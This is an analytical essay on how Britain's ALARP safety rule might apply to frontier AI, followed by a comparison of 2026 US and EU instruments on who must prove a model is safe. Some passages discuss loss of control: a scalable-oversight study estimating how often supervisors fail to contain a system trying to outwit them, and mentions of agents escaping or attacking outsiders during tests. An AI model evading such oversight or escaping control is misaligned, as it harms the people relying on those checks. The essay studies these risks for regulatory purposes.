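The classic statement of the rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Board argued that securing every roadway in its mines would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith said a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave the risk alone only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the effort and expense of averting it. Asquith added that the owner must do this calculation before the accident.

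The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats this as a presumption in favour of safety. Its staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*, gives two extreme examples. It would obviously be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees, but obviously not to spend the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a precaution only if it is worth more than it costs. Under ALARP, a company may leave a precaution out only if

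cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor,

as UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's position, expresses it. HSE has no formula for the factor, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to set it. According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Not every judge likes the test. In a 2011 Supreme Court case about noise in factories, Lord Mance criticised it as an unjustified addition to the wording of the law, a criticism that the safety magazine SHP also reported.

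Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls, and its records show that the system's mistakes cause one death every two years. A second check by a person would prevent half of these deaths, at a cost of £800,000 a year. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal workplace injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Rounding this to £2 million, the check is worth

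1/4 × £2 million = £500,000 a year.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the check. With a disproportion factor of 2, the service would have to pay anything up to £1 million, so it would have to add the check. The calculation is useful because the service knows how often the system fails.

### How much risk is too much

HSE asks whether a risk is tolerable before it compares costs. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A company must reduce an unacceptable risk or stop the activity, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. People put up with tolerable risks for benefits such as jobs or electricity, on the understanding that somebody has assessed the risk properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically. Broadly acceptable risks are those that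 people already treat as trivial in daily life.

HSE gives rough limits for the risk of death. The highest yearly risk it considers tolerable is 1 in 1,000 for nearly all workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have to bear a risk in the wider interest of society. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups, although a company must still take any reasonably practicable precaution. For a major industrial site, the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people must be no higher than 1 in 5,000 a year.

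The limit for large accidents came from a political judgement about one place, the cluster of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable once the sites had been improved. HSE warns that the figure may not be valid even for burst dams or crushes at sports grounds. The three regions began as a framework for nuclear power, and according to the edition available from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, other industries need not have exactly the same limits. Applying these figures to AI therefore goes beyond their intended use.

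Regulators can rarely decide a case from the limits alone. Even in construction, one of the more dangerous industries, only about 1 worker in 21,000 was killed on the job in 1999/2000. Gas accidents killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because the people they put at risk were often young tenants.

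### The company has to justify the risk first

Unlike liability, ALARP imposes a duty that inspectors can enforce from the first day of work, even when nobody has been hurt. The two can look alike in an ordinary workplace because most employers never send HSE a file. Inspectors also judge precautions a company has only proposed, as HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* makes clear, so ALARP is not simply an alternative to demanding evidence before release.

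In the most dangerous industries, the company has to convince a regulator in advance. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men, Britain barred companies from operating offshore installations until HSE had accepted a safety case for them. Nuclear operators also need a safety case before starting up a reactor. Large chemical sites have to submit safety reports, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* covers how those reports should demonstrate that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

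An AI developer under the same kind of rule would have to list the ways its model could cause serious harm and the precautions available against each. It would have to adopt each precaution or explain why the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and submit all this before the model reached a stage where it could cause that harm. A developer with no evidence about a precaution it had left out would fail to justify the omission, because it bears the burden of proof.

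A writer can accept that society must live with some risk from AI without proposing ALARP. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which assumes that some attacks and accidents will happen, but they give most of the work of preparing for them to governments and defenders. Zamalloa-Chion does call for AI risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", and thinks many people are far too comfortable with high probabilities of extinction, but also opposes rules that would lead companies to produce fake low probabilities backed by clever experiments.

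### Which costs count

HSE treats a company's ability to afford a precaution as irrelevant, which would be awkward for AI companies. A start-up with little money would have to meet the same standard as Google.

The second concerns competitors. HSE considers a railway operator whose safety measures might raise fares and lead some passengers to travel by car, which is more dangerous. The operator does not have to take this into account, because it controls only its own railway, but HSE thinks the government could properly do so. AI companies often argue that if they slow down, a less careful rival will get ahead. By HSE's reasoning, they could make that argument to lawmakers setting the rule, but could not use it to excuse a missing precaution.

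HSE's rules might also undercount the losses caused by delay. They deal mainly with costs to the company, such as equipment, maintenance and lost productivity, but if a precaution delays a model by three months, patients and other users also lose something. Lawmakers who wanted an AI rule to address the critics' point about delay would have to add those losses explicitly.

### The same sum for a catastrophe

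Imagine a chemical plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people. This is within HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000, so the plant may operate if it keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable. A better valve would halve the chance. On average it would prevent

1/20,000 × 50 = 1/400 of a death a year,

which is worth £5,000 at £2 million per life. With a disproportion factor of ten, the company would have to install the valve if it cost anything up to £50,000 a year.

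If an AI model had the same 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a billion people, a precaution that halved that chance would be worth £100 billion a year, or £1 trillion with the factor of ten. No AI company has revenue anywhere near that, but affordability is no excuse, so a company that could not pay for the precaution would have to stop.

Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident at the plant from records of valves and pipes. Nobody has comparable records for the AI model, and the answer depends heavily on the probability chosen.

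| Yearly chance of a billion deaths | Value of halving it | Most the developer would have to spend, with a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £100 billion a year | £1 trillion a year |
| 1 in 1 million | £1 billion a year | £10 billion a year |
| 1 in 10 million | £100 million a year | £1 billion a year |

Suppose the precaution costs £5 billion a year. The developer would have to take it if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 2 million, and could refuse if it were lower. No one can say whether the true chance is above or below that threshold. The claim that the precaution halves the risk is just as hard to check. If it reduced the risk by only 1 per cent, it would be worth a fiftieth as much.

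HSE tells companies to vary uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. This is good advice for a plant whose accident rate might be twice as high as the engineers think, but for an AI catastrophe it confirms only that the calculation cannot decide the matter.

The value per life is also doubtful here, because it reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk, which is a poor guide to what a society would pay to avoid its own destruction. In 2001, when the figure was £1 million, it meant that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000.

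### Russell's limit

Stuart Russell argues that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, then an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), which quotes him, compares this limit with estimates by AI executives. Sundar Pichai of Google put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 25 per cent. Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

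That comparison is inexact because Russell's limit is per year and the executives' estimates have no time period. His multiple would fit a 10 per cent risk over a century, or about 1 in 1,000 a year. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade. Franzen (2026) reports this estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but rejects that level of alarm. Hubinger's estimate works out to about 1 per cent a year, which is a million times Russell's looser limit and ten million times his stricter one.

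The nuclear figure also varies. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives Russell's example as a one-in-a-million risk of meltdown. American regulators use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 for damage to a reactor core. In Zamalloa-Chion's table, limits for a large release of radioactive material range from 1 in 100,000 a year in Japan to 1 in 10 million in France and Russia. Russell's figure of 1 in 10 million therefore matches only the strictest limits for a large release.

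It is also unclear how much stricter the limit for extinction should be. Russell makes it 10 to 100 times stricter than his limit for a meltdown, although extinction would kill far more people. The British limits for individuals and for large accidents give very different answers when applied to a world population of 8 billion.

| Basis for the limit | Yearly chance of extinction it would allow | Average deaths a year at that chance |
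|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| Russell's looser figure | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Russell's stricter figure | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| HSE's limit for 50 deaths, reduced in proportion to the number killed | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |

HSE wrote its limit for individuals with the neighbours of a factory or power station in mind. It would allow an absurd number of deaths if it were applied to everyone in the world. The last row is only an extrapolation, and no one could ever show that a risk was so small. But it suggests that Russell's figures are not extreme by the standards of industrial safety. Their weakness is that a developer cannot demonstrate that it meets them.

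Russell's more general advice avoids this difficulty. He told an Indian summit that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. For some consequences, such as a medical system missing a diagnosis, a developer could measure the risk and compare it with the limit.

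### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the risk that a superintelligent AI will escape human control. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he said it was not enough for them to "feel good about it". His model is the physicist Arthur Compton, who is supposed to have approved the first nuclear test in 1945 only after estimating the chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere. Tegmark and three of his students at MIT named the probability of escape the "Compton constant" after him, and Tegmark estimates it at 90 per cent.

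The students' paper with Tegmark, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), studies a plan in which a trusted AI system supervises a slightly more capable one, which then supervises the next. The researchers treat each step as a contest between a supervisor and a system trying to outwit it. They had language models of different abilities play four games, including a debate and a search for a flaw hidden in code, and worked out how the supervisor's chance of winning depends on the gap in ability. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1 point in 11.

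If the final system were 400 points above the first supervisor, the best chain of supervisors would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in the debate game and about 10 per cent of the time in the code game. The failure rate, or Compton constant, would therefore be about 48 per cent for the debate game and about 90 per cent for the code game. Larger gaps made success less likely.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. The supervised system is always trying to win, so the figures estimate the chance of failing to contain a hostile system, not the chance that a system will be hostile. The supervisors have no help from outside the game, such as a disconnected network. The calculation also assumes that skill at these games will improve with general ability in future systems as it does in present ones. The paper presents the method as a way to estimate loss of control once researchers have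 tested it in more realistic settings. The method usefully shows that a particular plan for supervising stronger systems could easily fail, but a regulator could not compare its output with a limit of 1 in 100 million.

The historical precedent is also weak. The Guardian gives Compton's figure as slightly less than 1 in 3 million, whereas the paper gives it as less than 3 in 100,000, about 90 times higher, and calls the story apocryphal. The physicists who studied the danger understood the theory of nuclear reactions well enough to calculate that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. That calculation was better than a probability, and AI researchers have no such theory of their systems.

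### Using a risk limit to choose what to test

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a more modest role for limits of this kind. They distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as give useful help with a biological weapon. A risk threshold is the likelihood and severity of harm that society will accept. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

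In the earlier example, an attacker needs instructions, materials and practical skill, and has a 1 in 200 chance of making a biological weapon. Suppose a government decides that no model may raise this chance above 1 in 100. If a model affects only the instructions, it may at most double the attacker's chance of finding usable ones. The developer can test this by giving volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty, half of them with the model and half without, and checking whether the model more than doubles their success rate. The 1 in 200 estimate may be badly wrong, but the test result is evidence that an outsider could check.

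Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating the acceptable risk. A company that sets a limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. The same limit can apply to hacking and to biological weapons, so effort goes where the danger is greater. Companies can also choose the cheapest way to get under the limit, and can replace a safety measure when a better one appears.

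Koessler and colleagues' main argument against risk thresholds, which Narayanan and Kapoor also make, is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about each step towards a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release, without asking any of them for the overall risk. This would make the overall estimate harder to manipulate, but it wouldn't make it accurate. The estimates for each step are multiplied together, so if each of five is three times too low, the result is 243 times too low.

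A limit also needs a precise scope. The American regulator of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, including debris and toxic gas. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same in total. For AI, a limit of 1 in 100 million per model would allow a total risk of about 1 in 2 million if companies released 50 such models in a year. Somebody also has to decide whether to count only the risk that a new model adds to the existing risk. If companies may assume that their rivals will release something equally dangerous, every company can claim that its own model adds almost no risk.

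For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions about frontier AI but not determine them until the estimates improve. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. But the frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed put no limit on the remaining risk, and Anthropic's August 2026 report rates that risk only in words.

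### Good practice instead of a probability

The legal test assumes that someone can estimate how likely the harm is. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories*, a 1989 House of Lords case, Lord Jauncey called the degree of likelihood "an important element in the equation". If ALARP were only an equation, it would fail for the gravest AI risks for the same reason that any other numerical rule would.

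In practice, HSE settles most cases without one. It first asks whether the company follows good practice, meaning precautions that the regulator has recognised as satisfying the law. HSE expects at least these precautions "irrespective of specific risk estimates". If good practice is to put a guard over a machine's moving parts, the company must fit one even if somebody uses the machine for only a minute. A company that wants to use a different method must show that it works at least as well. It also cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify falling short of an established standard.

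This part of the rule would transfer well to AI. A regulator could require developers to isolate hacking tests from the internet, run monitors that can block an agent's actions, protect model weights from theft, and release new models to a small group first. The incidents of 2026 give good reason for the first two, and an inspector could check all four measures without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A developer that thought a measure unnecessary for its model would have to explain why. Although compulsory, these measures would be much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor want than a limit on extinction risk.

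HSE decides what counts as good practice through discussion with employers, trade unions, engineers and other government bodies, and it does not make a precaution compulsory merely because a few careful companies have adopted it. In AI, where a handful of companies make the most capable models, this process could let those companies negotiate a low standard for themselves. The discussion would also have to move quickly, because a precaution that contains this year's models may be too weak for next year's.

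Good practice also comes from experience, which is scarcest for the most worrying risks. HSE acknowledges that good practice may not exist for hazards that are new or poorly studied. For a new technology, the company should follow existing good practice as far as it can, then look for further precautions and presume that it must take them. Common sense is often enough to judge whether a precaution is required. If it is cheap and clearly reduces the danger, the company has to take it, whatever the exact probability of harm.

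When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. Under this procedure, an AI developer would have to plan for an agent that tries to escape, even without agreement on how likely that is. Without limits, the procedure could justify almost any precaution against almost any imaginable disaster. HSE therefore normally considers only reasonably foreseeable events, with an exception for very unlikely ones that would have extreme consequences, such as an earthquake at a major chemical site. An agent that attacks outsiders during a test is now foreseeable, because it has happened. The two sides already disagree about whether human extinction falls under HSE's exception or is only an imaginary disaster.

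ALARP can also lead to a ban. HSE considers an activity unacceptable if the risk is so high, and so hard to control, that nobody could feel confident in any reasonable precaution. Britain banned the manufacture and use of the chemical 2-naphthylamine on these grounds in 1967, after doctors had seen it cause bladder cancer in workers who handled it. A regulator could reach the same conclusion about a future AI system without putting a number on the risk, if its developer had no controls that anyone trusted. But to prevent a catastrophe, the regulator would have to ban the system before there was any such record of harm.

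## Who must prove what under the laws and bills of 2026?

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a regulator to accept that a frontier model is safe before its developer releases it. The closest equivalent is a voluntary European code, under which developers must themselves judge the risk acceptable before going ahead. The main American bill would let the government stop a dangerous model, but the government would have to justify doing so.

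### What became of the "FDA drug"

On 6 May, Kevin Hassett compared AI models to FDA-regulated drugs while describing an executive order that, according to Bloomberg Law, the White House was still studying. The comparison was dropped by the end of the month. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played it down inside the administration (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March, argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months anyway, so the country should strengthen its own computer systems instead of constraining American companies.

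The voluntary draft order that leaked in May would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, and it explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump still called off the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Sacks had each spoken to him since the previous evening.

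Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. As published by the Federal Register, it cuts the period of access to at most 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. The order also keeps the clause on licensing, which stops agencies from using that part of the order to create a licensing requirement. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reads the clause as forbidding an "FDA for AI", but Congress could still pass a licensing requirement.

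The order doesn't require developers to show anything. The government can measure how well a model hacks, but the order sets no limit on the remaining risk and gives officials no power to hold a model back. Early access can still help defenders repair their systems, but it gives the public little evidence of safety because the benchmark is classified. Görgen contrasts this arrangement with the FDA, a civilian agency whose evaluations are public and whose decisions companies can challenge in court.

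The White House added a second set of voluntary commitments on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). On 3 December it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before those standards are settled. An auditor can usefully show that a company has the controls it promised, but because the commitments are voluntary, a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaching a licence condition.

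### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do to reduce the risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

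This requires developers to show only that they followed their own rules and described them honestly. SB 53 sets no limit on the risk that may remain. If a company's framework allowed it to release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, the company could do so without breaking the framework. California's 2024 bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

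### What the European code adds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Developers of such models have had to assess and reduce those risks since August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. (The separate rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU postponed them this summer.)

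The Act doesn't say how much systemic risk is acceptable. A code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for deciding. The code covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs it must define in advance what would make each risk acceptable, mainly using measurable levels of capability. The developer then tests the model and allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it before developing the model further, releasing it or using it.

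The margin can determine the outcome. Suppose a developer's biological weapons limit allows a model to at most double volunteers' success at a harmless stand-in task. In a small trial, the model raises their success by a factor of 1.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.3. The best estimate is within the limit, but the interval extends above 2, so the data do not rule out a breach. A developer that applied the margin would run a larger trial or strengthen its safeguards before release, because weak evidence would count against it, as it does against a drug company.

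Before releasing a model, the developer normally has to send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The report is close to a safety case, but the developer chooses both the risk limit and the safety margin, and can release the model without the office's approval. The Commission can later demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

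Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025. They must still show the Commission that they comply with the Act in some other adequate way, but they are not bound by the code's promise to stop when a risk is unacceptable.

### The FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk

The main American bill is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, respectively. The bill covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It counts only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

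Unlike SB 53, the bill defines how much risk may remain. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The bill gives no formula. One natural reading is that, if *B* is the value of the benefits and a catastrophe would do harm *H* with probability *p*, the safeguards are adequate when

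*pH* < *B*.

The largest acceptable probability is then *B*/*H*. Imagine a model that is worth $100 billion a year to its users and could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The test would allow a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to

$100 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1/100.

That is 1,000 times the 1 in 100,000 that *Affirmative safety* suggests for loss of control, though that figure has no time period. For a disaster costing $2 billion, the test would not restrict this model, because the benefits would outweigh the harm even if the disaster were certain to happen every year.

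The answer also depends on what counts as a benefit. If users already have an older model that does nearly everything the new one does, the new model might add only $5 billion a year. Counting only that extra benefit would reduce the acceptable chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe to 1 in 2,000. The bill does not specify which comparison to make. Its definition also does not require a developer to take a cheap precaution once the benefits outweigh the risk, whereas the British ALARP rule would.

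The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but the bill's test relies on anticipated benefits rather than benefits shown in trials, and people who never use the model may bear the risk. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, and could make the test much stricter by requiring good evidence for the benefits and counting only those that people couldn't get more safely.

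### Who would check the developers

The bill has three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report by the time of release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer is one that, over three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would also have to publish a framework, undergo a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework, and register with the government. To register, a company would have to give its address and owners, but would not have to show that its models are safe.

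A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. It would have to hire an independent, government-licensed verifier. To get the licence, the verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are good enough to ensure acceptable safeguards. It would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. The verifier would assess models that the developer uses only internally as well as those it sells.

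A company can satisfy SB 53 by faithfully following a weak framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to check compliance and also say whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, recommending changes if they are not. The government would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give the verifier a reason to be critical even though the developer hires it.

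The revenue test leaves a gap. A start-up that had spent $20 billion on training but sold almost nothing would be in neither of the upper tiers, however capable its model, so it would not need a verifier or even a framework. This gap would matter most if a company kept its best model in-house.

The verification system would also take time to set up. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a very large developer would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If officials took the full 180 days and then issued that licence immediately, the requirement would start about 18 months after the bill became law, and the models that were most capable when it passed might already be obsolete.

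### Developers would still decide whether to release

An obvious objection to the bill is that it lets the company that profits from a model decide whether to release it. The company's framework must explain how it uses its risk assessments to make that decision, but no verifier or official has to agree before the release. The regular assessments don't have to coincide with releases either, so a company could launch a model and replace it between two reports, although the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment.

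The bill's text also supports this objection. After an unfavourable report, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The verifier then has a week to say whether that is enough. The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or failing to respond. It lists no fine for having inadequate safeguards or for rejecting the verifier's advice. Regulations could close part of this gap, since the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and developers would have to follow the frameworks they publish.

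Supporters can reply that such a report would still be hard to ignore. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The bill also leaves ordinary liability law in place, so if the model later hurt someone, the victims' lawyers could show that an expert had warned the company. These are real incentives, but they are weaker for catastrophes too large for the company to pay for.

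### Stopping a model by emergency order

The government could override the developer's decision only in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the company a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. To renew it, the Secretary must make a new finding based on current facts.

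The company can ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This puts the burden of proof on the government, but the standard may be low. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but in American rules on government contracts it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than "more likely than not". A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so judges would mostly defer to the Secretary.

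The word "imminent" may also restrict the government less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Read literally, the Secretary would only have to show that the risk exists now, not that the disaster is about to happen. A model that could help someone build a weapon next year might qualify today. A court might read the word more narrowly, especially since breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

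Even on the broad reading, the Secretary would need evidence that the model is dangerous, not just a lack of evidence that it is safe. The EPA had the same problem with chemicals before 2016. The government would be in a better position than the EPA was, because the verifiers would see the company's records and would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

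The bill covers accidents during testing in less detail. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less damage than the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, though OpenAI would probably have had to report it as a loss of control. After the attack, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

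### Anthropic's draft puts a judge first

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft measures harm much as the FRONTIER Act does, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block a model, because it could not block one itself.

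This matters most when a release is irreversible. Suppose a company announces on Monday that it will publish a model's weights on Friday. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop it on Tuesday and defend the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to get a judge to block the release by Friday. Judges can move that fast in an emergency, but the department would need its evidence ready. If it didn't get the order in time, anyone could download the model before the court had heard the full case.

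The argument for requiring a judge is reasonable, because an official who can stop a company's product at once can also use that power to punish a company the government dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". The FRONTIER Act tries to limit the danger by other means: short deadlines, a hearing, reports to Congress, and a rule that no other federal official, including the president, may restrict models on the same grounds.

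Anthropic's draft is also weaker on outside checks. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic has called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and told lawmakers it will rewrite it, but that would not change who has to prove what to a judge.

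### The Senate's duty of care

Senators negotiated a different approach in September. No text is public, but Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products. According to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers would have a duty of care to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

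The senators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Unlike an ordinary negligence suit, this would put a burden on the company before any harm occurred. But the company would have to prove only that it was taking reasonable steps, not that its model was safe.

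The power to block could make the rule much stricter, depending on details the senators had not settled. The Senate bill would come close to drug approval if the government could block a model because its developer had not provided convincing evidence, but it would work more like the FRONTIER Act if the government first had to show that the model was dangerous. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

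### The bills run out of time

The American bills have little time left. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page records only the bill's introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees. Subramanyam had hoped for a committee vote in September. Groups that favour regulation had reservations about the bill, as the title of ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) suggests. Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election.

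Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, so the next versions may be stricter. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has already published her own framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Either proposal would normally need President Trump's signature to become law.

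Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the FRONTIER Act is meant to override. Until Congress acts, those laws remain the main binding American rules on what frontier developers must disclose.

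### Where the burden lies

| Instrument and its status | Who must show what | How convincingly | When | Risk that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | Nobody has to show anything; the government measures hacking ability | Classified benchmark | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No limit |
| White House Accord (signed, voluntary) | Companies: they have safety teams, auditors and internal controls | Minimum standards still to come | Teams and auditors by 31 December 2026 | Depends on those standards |
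| SB 53 (in force) | Large developers: they follow their own frameworks | Honest public reports | By the time of release | Whatever the framework allows |
| EU AI Act and code (in force; signing the code is voluntary) | The developer: systemic risk is acceptable | Detailed justification with a safety margin | Before release, and during development | A limit the developer sets |
| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | Very large developers: their safeguards are adequate. The government: an emergency order is justified | The verifier's judgement; "adequate evidence" for an order | At least every six months; an order at any time | Less than the anticipated benefits |
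| Anthropic's draft (not introduced, under revision) | The government: a catastrophic risk is imminent | Enough to persuade a federal judge | Before a court blocks the model | Anything short of an imminent catastrophic risk |
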